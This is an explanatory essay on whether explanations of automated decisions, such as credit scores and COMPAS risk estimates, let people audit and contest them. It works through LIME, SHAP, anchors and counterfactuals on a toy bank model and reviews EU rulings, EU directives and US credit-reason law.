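# Explanations of automated decisions and whether they allow outsiders to check and contest them

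## What it means to explain, audit and contest an automated decision

Automated decision-making is the use of computer models to decide about individual people, whether or not a member of staff is also involved. Banks use such models to grant or refuse loans, employers to choose whom to interview, health insurers to approve or deny treatment, and American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The affected person is the person the decision is about, and the decision-maker is the organisation that uses the model and is responsible for the result. Many laws require decision-makers to give affected people some explanation, on the assumption that people who know how a decision was made can tell whether it was wrong and do something about it.

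Explaining a decision means giving an account of what produced the model's output. Auditing a system means examining it independently of the decision-maker, so the auditor may be a regulator, a researcher or a journalist. Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong and that the decision-maker should reverse it. Each of these can easily happen without the others. An applicant may fully understand a refusal but have no ground for challenging it, or may win a challenge without knowing how the model works, for example by proving that the bank mistook her for someone with the same name.

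### From a person's data to a decision

Decision-makers usually want to know something that nobody can observe yet, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. They estimate it from things they can observe, like income, debts and past payments. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes this process in a way that shows where it can fail. The decision-maker holds a record of the person's data. A model that developers have fitted to past cases turns the record into a score, typically an estimated probability. The decision-maker chooses a threshold and approves everyone whose score is above it. Choosing the threshold is a policy decision. A bank that lowers its threshold will lend to more people who default but turn away fewer who would have repaid.

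The bank approves a loan if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data on file, p̂ the fitted model and τ the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this decision with two standards. It is "epistemically correct" if the person's true data and the true probability would have led to the same result at the same threshold. It is "normatively correct" if the bank lends to someone who will repay or refuses someone who will not. A decision can therefore be wrong because the data on file or the model's estimate is inaccurate. Even when both are accurate, it can be normatively incorrect, because some people will turn out differently from most others with the same data.

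A toy bank with only two inputs makes this concrete. It calculates

Score = 0.2 + 0.3·I + 0.2·D + 0.2·I·D

where I is 1 if the applicant has sufficient income and 0 if not, and D is 1 if the file shows no default on an earlier loan and 0 if it shows one. The last term is a bonus for having both. Approval needs a score above 0.6.

| Sufficient income (I) | No recorded default (D) | Score | Decision |
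|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approval |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | refusal |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | refusal |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | refusal |

Consider an applicant in the second row. She earns enough, her file shows a default, she scores 0.5, and the bank turns her down.

### Who wants to check the decision

The applicant wants to know which facts the bank relied on, whether they are true, and what she can do now. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, add that people in her position often also need to know their legal rights.

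Her lawyer, by contrast, has to find facts that will support a case. Some of these may be in proprietary material about the model and its training data, which only the other side can see. Access is not always enough, either. Mansi and colleagues describe a study by Jin and Salehi of American public defenders who had to scrutinise forensic software. The defenders could get performance evaluations but still struggled to build a case, partly because they found it hard to understand how such tools are made and used. A court then has to judge whether the decision was lawful. An explanation designed for someone else may be of little use here too. Mansi and colleagues cite research in which judges did not find standard statements of the form "with a higher income you would have got the loan" intuitive.

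Regulators and professional auditors look at the system as a whole. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), they may demand rigorous documentation that the system complies with legal and ethical standards, which is much more than a sentence addressed to one customer. Researchers and journalists mostly ask about patterns, such as whether errors fall more heavily on one group. Often someone inside the process, such as a doctor who works with a diagnostic model, must decide when to overrule it and may be liable for the result. Mansi and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial reason to build useful explanations for the doctor but much less reason to build them for the patient.

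The roles overlap. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) summarises interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people sometimes adopted one another's viewpoints and wanted explanations of both single cases and the model's overall behaviour. They also valued access to the team that built the system.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) gives an early indication of how far ordinary explanations fall short of these needs. In it, experts on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assessed sample explanations of a bank's automated decisions. They generally found the samples hard to understand, incomplete, and unsuitable for a customer who wanted to understand the decision, verify that it was lawful and fair, or contest it. Their view was the same whether the bank's refusal had been right or mistaken. These are expert opinions about particular samples, so they don't measure what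 real customers could do with them.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

The toy bank's formula is an inherently interpretable model, because anyone who has it can recalculate every score and see what each input does. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after developers have built the model. People use post-hoc methods on black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies that term both to models too complicated for any human to comprehend and to models that their owners keep secret. The toy formula would be a black box in the second sense if the bank didn't publish it.

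Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations partly on logical grounds. If an explanation matched everything the black box computes, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. So the explanation must differ from the model somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90 percent of people is wrong for the other 10 percent, and the recipient cannot tell which group she is in. Even when an explanation matches the model's outputs, it can misdescribe how the model produced them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, and both correlate with race. A second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions and yield the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the original never used race.

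Rudin's alternative is to build readable models from the start. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as loan files, she argues that complicated models are often little or no more accurate than readable ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. She reports that it predicts rearrest no more accurately than a model of three rules about age and past offences. People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Her argument is strongest for data in tables, which most decisions about loans, benefits and bail use. It is weaker for text and images, where Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) note in *Anchors* that almost no readable system of rules is suitable.

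An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and who believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

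Jacovi and Goldberg also show why asking users is a poor test of faithfulness. A system meant to explain a model's verdicts on a text could highlight random meaningful words when the verdict is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust verdicts that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement measures only plausibility. They are equally strict with Rudin's side of the argument, holding that someone has to verify any claim that a model is inherently interpretable. Later work, for example, cast doubt on researchers' earlier belief that "attention", a component of language models that weights the words of a text, could be read directly as an explanation. They also think perfect faithfulness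 is unattainable for complex models and would rather measure it by degrees.

### Four explanations of one refusal

Four post-hoc methods recur in the literature. Each explains one output at a time and can work by feeding the model altered inputs and observing the results.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method creates many altered copies of the person's data and obtains the model's score for each. It gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original, then fits a simple linear formula, usually with only a few inputs, to the weighted results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. The toy bank has only four possible files. Suppose the applicant's own file counts fully, a file that differs in one input counts a quarter, and a file that differs in both counts a sixteenth.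 The best-fitting formula is 0.168 + 0.34·I + 0.36·D, which gives her 0.508, while her real score is 0.5. In this formula, the clean record matters slightly more than income. If all four files count equally, the coefficients become 0.40 for income and 0.30 for the record, so income matters more. Whoever runs the method has to choose how quickly the weight falls with distance.

LIME is useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. LIME's explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, nearly always in the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows that the classifier will not be as accurate on posts from other sources.

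SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is also a feature attribution, meaning an explanation that gives each input a share of the output. It borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The starting point, or base value, is the average score over all applicants. The method then reveals the person's inputs one by one, records how far each revelation moves the expected score, and averages these movements over every order in which the inputs could appear. For input j among d inputs, the share is

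φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where S runs through all sets of inputs that leave out j, and v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S keep the person's values and the others vary. Lundberg and Lee take this average over people who share the values in S. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, describe a widely used variant that lets the remaining inputs vary as they do in the whole population. If the four types of applicant are equally common, the two versions agree.

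Before any of the refused applicant's inputs are known, her expected score is the average of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.5. Revealing her income first raises the expectation to 0.7, the average of the two scores that people with sufficient income get, and revealing the default next lowers it to 0.5. In the other order, the default lowers the expectation to 0.35 and the income then raises it to 0.5. Income adds 0.2 in one order and 0.15 in the other, so its share is the average, +0.175. The default record's share is −0.175. Together with the base value, the shares always add up to the person's score, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that only one additive division has this property and also meets two further conditions, one of which is that an input's share must not fall when its contribution to the model grows. Here the shares cancel out because they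 account for the difference between the applicant's score and the average, which is zero. The calculation does not use the threshold of 0.6 that she failed to reach.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors two years after LIME. An anchor is an if-then rule such that the model nearly always gives the same decision to cases that satisfy it. The rule's precision is the share of those cases that get the same decision, which they required to be at least 95 percent, and its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. The search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition, among those true of the person, that gives the highest precision, until the rule is precise enough. In the toy bank, the empty rule has a precision of 75 percent because the bank refuses three of the four types. Adding "has sufficient income" lowers the precision to 50 percent. Adding "has a recorded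 default" raises it to 100 percent, with a coverage of one half, so the search stops there. On real data from the website Lending Club, one anchor was that a FICO credit score of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan".

A counterfactual explanation states which changed inputs would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received the loan with £45,000. To find such a statement, a computer looks for an alternative set of data x′ that makes the following quantity small:

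λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the desired score y′, and the second penalises moving away from the person's real data x. The program raises λ step by step until the result is close enough to the desired score. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then adding up the results, because this favours explanations that change only a few inputs. For the refused applicant, one change is enough, since she would score 0.9 without the recorded default.

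So the applicant could receive four correct accounts of her refusal. All of them would be exactly the same if the default on her file belonged to somebody else. The methods take the file as given, and whether it is true is a fact about the world outside the model. (They have other limits, which depend on how complex the model is and on who chooses the settings.)

### Contest and recourse

That missing fact determines what she should do next. If she really defaulted and accepts the bank's policy, she needs recourse, which is a way to change her circumstances so that the next decision is favourable. If the record is false, she needs to contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the two by what the affected person believes. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision as valid and wants to become someone the bank would approve, while someone who contests it believes she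 already is such a person.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, showed how to calculate recourse. Their program searches for the easiest set of changes that would flip a linear model's decision. It considers only changes the person can make, which excludes lowering one's age or giving up a doctorate. A lender could attach the resulting list to a refusal, with entries such as reducing the number of credit cards from five to three. If the search finds nothing, that proves the person has no recourse under that model.

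The refused applicant may be in that position. Her income already counts as sufficient, and if the default is true and stays on file permanently, nothing she does will raise her score above 0.5. The counterfactual explanation is still accurate, but she cannot act on it. Whether an applicant can change the outcome also depends on where the bank sets its threshold. Someone with a permanent default and a low income, who scores 0.2, could get the loan by finding a better-paid job if the threshold were 0.45, but not if it were 0.6.

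Contesting a decision requires evidence of error, and Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds that should persuade a decision-maker committed to its own standards. The simplest is evidence of wrong data. If the applicant proves that the default belongs to someone else with the same name, her correct score is 0.9, and the bank can uphold the refusal only by going against its own model. The second is evidence of predictive multiplicity, where equally good models give different results for the same person, so that her refusal depends on which model the bank happened to pick. The third is evidence the model could not have used, such as the handwritten notes and earlier drafts a student produces after a detector flags their work as cheating.

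Data errors are not rare. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and Rudin calculates that if staff mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake (about 73 percent if errors are independent). Wachter and colleagues consider counterfactual explanations especially useful here, because a company may hold tens of thousands of items about a person and, as they read the GDPR, does not have to tell her which of them mattered. An explanation that mentions the default tells her where to look. Whether she finds an error there and can prove it depends on documents that no explanation of the model contains.

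### One decision or many

Some errors cannot be detected from any single case. Suppose the toy bank's files contain a false default for one in a hundred applicants from one part of town and five in a hundred from another. The bank will give every wrongly refused applicant with sufficient income the same sentence about a recorded default. To discover the difference, somebody has to collect many files, know where the applicants live, and check the defaults against an independent source. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactual explanations do not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess fairness or racial bias.

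A single explanation can still hint at discrimination. When the researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test, the counterfactuals for the black students in their examples included a change of race to white. Anyone who read one would learn that race affected the prediction. But this worked because race was among the inputs, and the researchers add that such influence does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. Evidence about a group also does not settle an individual case, since the bank could refuse too many people from one part of town and still be right to refuse this applicant.

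The refused applicant, her lawyer and an outside auditor may thus need different things: a true record, access to the model, or thousands of other people's files. Two separate questions about explanations remain: whether outsiders can check a decision without one, and whether an explanation alone is enough to check it.

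## The right to an explanation in European law

The European Union is one of the places where the refused applicant would have the strongest claim to an explanation. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to tell people how they use their data, with extra duties when a computer decides on its own. Lawyers argued for years about whether those duties include explaining an individual decision. In 2025 the EU's highest court held that they do. National courts have since ruled that many of the people who are scored cannot use this right.

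### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, made without meaningful human involvement, that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. The article does not list an explanation among the safeguards.

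Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require an organisation to tell a person about solely automated decision-making, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and envisaged consequences of the decision-making. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from her, Article 14 when it gets them from someone else, and Article 15 when she asks. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her data, in which she could spot a debt default wrongly recorded as hers.

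In the GDPR, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which lists safeguards that should accompany automated decisions. Recitals are introductory statements in which EU legislators set out their purposes. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals do not create rights by themselves.

### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

Goodman and Flaxman started the debate in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They wrote that the GDPR would effectively give people a right to ask for an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. They focused mostly on what this would require of machine learning, and thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how the inputs relate to the predictions.

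Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They separated explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision. The toy bank would give the first kind by stating that it considers income and past defaults, and the second by telling the applicant that her recorded default led to the refusal. An organisation can explain a specific decision only after taking it. But the duties in Articles 13 and 14 arise around the time it obtains the data, usually before any decision, so they can cover only the general kind. A request under Article 15 may come later, but that article uses the same words, including "envisaged" consequences, which are future ones. Wachter and her co-authors concluded that Article 15 also requires only the general kind.

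They also relied on the legislative history. The European Parliament had wanted to include an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text mentions it only in the recital. They thought legislators had left it out of the binding safeguards on purpose, leaving people with only a limited "right to be informed". They did not think this was a good outcome, and recommended changes that would give people more.

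In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles argued instead from the purpose of the articles that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. It should at least let her use her other rights, including the right to contest. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation could be kept apart, because the models in question are deterministic, so anyone who fully understands the system and knows the inputs can work out how it reached a particular result. That is true of the toy bank, but it is less helpful when a model has hundreds of inputs and the person has no expert to consult.

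The disagreement was mainly about how much weight to give to what legislators had removed from the text, compared with the purpose of what remained. In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities asked organisations to find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt later joined Russell in proposing counterfactual explanations, which companies could provide whether or not the law required them.

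### When a score is itself a decision

All these rights apply only when a decision is solely automated, which is a problem when one company calculates a score and another uses it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that estimates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and provides the estimates to lenders and other companies.

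A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked the bureau for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered incorrect. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to intervene, so OQ sued it, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the CJEU.

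The CJEU identified three conditions in Article 22. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the probability automatically. On the third condition, the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it.

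Its main argument was that any narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its calculation. The applicant might have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank generally could not give one because it does not have the information.

Besides extending the duty to explain, the ruling requires a bureau whose scores count as decisions to qualify for one of the three exceptions in Article 22, because the CJEU reads that article as a prohibition in principle. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German law on scoring provided a valid exception, since it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

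But the result depends on how much the lender relies on the score. If the lender treats it as a minor factor among many, calculating it is not a decision under Article 22, and the person cannot demand an explanation of it from the bureau. She usually has no way of knowing how the lender uses the score.

### What the explanation must contain

The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it gave her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

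An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had met its obligation, although it had supplied nothing new. CK sued again. This time the court appointed an expert, who listed what the company would at least have to provide:

- the personal data it had processed to form each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
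- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Viennese court thought that only such information would let anyone verify what the company said. It feared that companies could otherwise give false information and the right would be useless.

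Different language versions of Article 15 emphasise that the information should be useful, relevant, important or intelligible, and the CJEU treated these meanings as complementary. It also considered the article's purpose, noting that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and what result it produced. The judges used Recital 71 to interpret the article, much as Selbst and Powles had wanted, and their ruling ended the argument over whether the right exists.

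The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied". Under this wording, the explanation must accurately describe how the decision was made, not just sound plausible, but the judgment does not specify a technical test for telling the difference.

It also rules out giving a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which would be a counterfactual explanation.

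A counterfactual explanation is much easier to understand than the expert's list, but much harder to check. A statistician working for CK could recalculate CK's score from the formula and her values, and use the other people's scores to check whether the company applied the same rule to everyone. The counterfactual explanation doesn't make either check possible. The CJEU was right that a formula does not explain much to most customers, but an explanation they understand can still be false.

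The CJEU held that a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that a country may not exclude access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, as Austrian law did. Data protection authorities don't depend on explanations written for customers, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need for their tasks.

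### National courts ask for a concrete decision

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, limited the right on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit rating at a bureau in April 2019. Such companies use ratings to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a negative rating can lead to an automatic refusal. Two years later, the man asked the bureau for information. The lower court sided with him because it considered the rating generally a decisive factor in how companies dealt with customers, but it did not establish whether anyone had refused him anything.

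The bureau complained that it was supposed to provide information because it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed and overturned the judgment. A court must find a concrete decision about the person that was strongly influenced by the score and had a legal or similarly significant effect, and the mere possibility that a score affects someone is not enough.

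Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). The lawyer Pfitzer (2026) describes the facts of the first case in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*. In 2023 SCHUFA sent the claimant a table of all the scores it had passed on about him over the previous twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations varied between 2.13 and 22.43 percent, and the letter did not explain the difference. A court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the most influential criteria and to explain the informative value of his score, though not to reveal the algorithm.

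The Federal Court set this judgment aside and sent the case back, as it did in the other three. It accepted that calculating the scores was a decision and that SCHUFA calculated them automatically. But the Dresden judges had considered it irrelevant whether the scores had actually affected the claimant. According to Pfitzer, the Federal Court held that the scores significantly affect him only if another company relies heavily on them in deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. This could exclude SCHUFA's "base score", which SCHUFA maintains it calculates only for people's own information and never sends to companies. The Dresden court must now check whether that is true.

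However, the German judges made the missing condition much easier to prove. The claimant needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that an unfavourable contract decision followed soon after. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares this sequence to lightning and thunder. Six higher regional courts had required claimants to prove more. The Federal Court also rejected the argument that banks must by law assess creditworthiness themselves, since such a duty does not show how much weight they give the score in practice. The ruling largely solves the problem the CJEU left open in 2023, at least for people whom a company has turned down.

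If the right exists, SCHUFA's 2023 letters did not satisfy it. They listed types of data, such as past payment problems and length of credit history, and rated each on a scale of plus and minus signs. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria behind these ratings and how it weighs the types of data against one another. It would also have to address obvious puzzles, such as the widely differing scores. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges also rejected the company's general claim that such an explanation would reveal a protected algorithm. A court or authority must weigh the secret against the customer's interest. Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that it is still open how much detail SCHUFA must give. The company has meanwhile introduced a score based on twelve published criteria.

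Part of the ruling limits the explanation's use as evidence of error. The Federal Court found that the GDPR gives people no right to an account of a score's informative value, because information about the scientific soundness of a scoring model goes beyond the right of access. The claimant may learn that a past default counted against him, and how heavily. To argue that the model is inaccurate, he would also need to know how often people with his score repay, and the GDPR gives him no right to that information.

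Hubrig objects more broadly that people can look into the calculation only after they have lost a loan or a flat because of it, which turns the right of access from a means of control into a way of limiting damage. The structure of the GDPR partly supports this criticism. Articles 13 and 14 require information about the logic before any decision, and the CJEU treats them as forming a whole with Article 15, so it is odd to make the same information depend on a refusal. The courts could reply that nobody can explain a particular result before it exists, but SCHUFA had already calculated many scores for the claimants.

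The requirement also makes it harder for outside auditors to compare how a bureau treats different groups. They need explanations from people with good scores as well as bad ones, and from people who have not applied for anything. An auditor who relies on volunteers to request explanations would mostly get them from people whom companies had turned away.

Germany may yet require more by statute. A new provision on scoring in its data protection act took effect on 20 November 2026. An earlier draft, which never became law, would have made bureaus disclose the data they use, the weights of the most influential criteria, the informative value of a score and who receives it (Blasek 2025). The Dresden court had used two of these phrases, and the Federal Court found both too vague. To illustrate the difficulty, Blasek notes that SCHUFA used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores.

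### Three newer rights

The EU has since created further rights to an explanation, which also cover decisions in which a person takes part. Article 86 of the AI Act applies to AI systems in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and access to public benefits. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers loans, and the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) protects people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers.

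| Law | What triggers the right | What the person can get | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |
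| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, a chance to respond, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation and a contact person, written reasons for serious measures, and a review | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

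The credit directive would help the refused applicant most. It applies whenever the assessment involved automated processing, so she would not have to show that the computer decided alone or that the score was decisive. She could also demand that the lender review the assessment and its decision. But she has these rights only against the lender. If the lender bought the score from a bureau, it may be unable to explain the calculation, as the CJEU assumed in 2023, and she would still need the GDPR to seek an explanation from the bureau.

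The Platform Work Directive has the most detailed rules on what happens after a decision. When a platform restricts or closes an account or refuses payment, it must give the worker written reasons by the day the measure takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Its contact person must be able to discuss the facts and reasons behind the decision. Drivers had already used the GDPR against Uber in the Dutch courts, but the directive also requires platforms to inform workers' representatives and authorities, who can look for patterns across many cases. Platforms must tell them the main parameters of their systems and how important each one is.

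Article 86 has the widest reach, but its status is the least certain. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment to the AI Act had come into force that month, postponing the duties for systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The European Commission had proposed postponing the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties of those who build and use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, with the other remedies. If the amendment postponed only the sections the Commission proposed, it did not delay Article 86, and the right has existed since 2 August 2026.

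The right to an explanation in Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027. The article refers to high-risk systems, but the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk has been postponed, so a company could argue that no system qualifies until then. The postponement also covers the duty to tell people that such a system is involved in decisions about them, and developers' duty to supply the documentation that a bank or employer would need to explain a decision.

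Scholars also differ on whether Article 86 covers credit scoring. Annex III suggests that it does, since it lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. But the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. The GDPR now provides one for solely automated decisions, and the credit directive provides one for consumer loans. Article 86 is better read as covering the cases these laws miss than as redundant, though both readings are possible. For example, the credit directive does not cover mortgages, and the GDPR right may not help if a member of staff genuinely weighed the score before refusing a mortgage. It is also unclear whether every scoring model counts as AI. The Commission's 2025 guidelines appear to exclude some uses of long-established statistical methods such as logistic regression, which is common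 in credit scoring.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

EU legislators are also negotiating changes to the GDPR itself. On 21 October 2026, member states agreed their negotiating position on simplifying the rules on data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The existing articles apply until the European Parliament and the Council adopt a common text.

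The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. A company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a member of staff could have taken it. Article 15 would still require information about such decisions, so more people might have a right to an explanation while fewer had grounds to object to the automation. The proposal would also let organisations refuse or charge for access requests they consider abusive because the person is pursuing something other than data protection. That could be a serious obstacle for someone who wants her file in order to sue a bank. Whether these changes become law, and in what form, depends on the negotiations.

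### How well technical methods fit the law

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived the properties an explanation would need under several areas of European law, including the GDPR, product safety and liability. These properties differed between areas. The researchers concluded that existing methods did not fully meet the requirements, especially that an explanation be correct about the model and indicate how confident one can be in it. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber reviewed the field again in 2026 and found that technical work on explanation was still a poor match for the legal rights.

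The rulings suggest some reasons. A counterfactual explanation shows how different data would have changed the decision, as the CJEU suggested, but not how the company weighs one type of data against another, which the German court also wants to know. LIME and SHAP produce what look like weights. But LIME's values depend on a setting that the user chooses, and a company that chooses it after the decision can hardly present the result as the procedure it "actually applied". SHAP's values do not show why the customer fell short of the threshold.

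Even a company that publishes its formula may struggle to meet the German requirement. In the toy bank, a recorded default lowers the score by 0.4 for someone with sufficient income but only by 0.2 for someone without it. Any single figure for a default would therefore be wrong for some customers, and the average would be wrong for all of them. The bank could state both figures, but a bureau whose 250 criteria affect one another would have to omit most combinations of criteria to keep its explanation concise. The courts have yet to decide which omissions are acceptable.

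## Duties to give reasons in the United States and the United Kingdom

In 1976, decades before the GDPR, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending, to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The duty covers refusals by loan officers as well as by computers, so an applicant does not have to show that a decision was automated or that a score was decisive. But ECOA requires less explanation than the European courts do, since the lender must name the main factors that counted against the applicant but need not explain how its model works.

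### Reasons for refusing credit

Under Regulation B, which implements ECOA, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state its principal reasons or tell her how to obtain them. It cannot say only that she missed the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for the regulation. Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, states that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and that the lender may not omit a principal one. If the age of her car was a principal factor, the notice must mention it, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

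The same interpretation advises that giving the applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The lender also need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice may say "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. ECOA does not entitle her to know the weight of each factor or the pass mark.

In a 2022 circular, the bureau listed the purposes that courts and Congress had given for the duty. One was to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions will be more careful. Another was to teach people how to improve their credit, and a third was to let them correct wrong information that a lender had relied on. The duty could deter discrimination even if few applicants read the notices, but only if lenders expect somebody to discover false reasons.

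### Checking the credit file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) lets the applicant look for mistakes in her credit file. A lender that refuses her partly because of a credit report must tell her so, name the credit bureau, and inform her that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute its contents. The bureau must generally investigate a dispute within 30 days and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify.

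If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. The CFPB treats these factors as separate from the reasons for the refusal. For example, a short credit history may have lowered the score, while the lender refused because of an unpaid debt.

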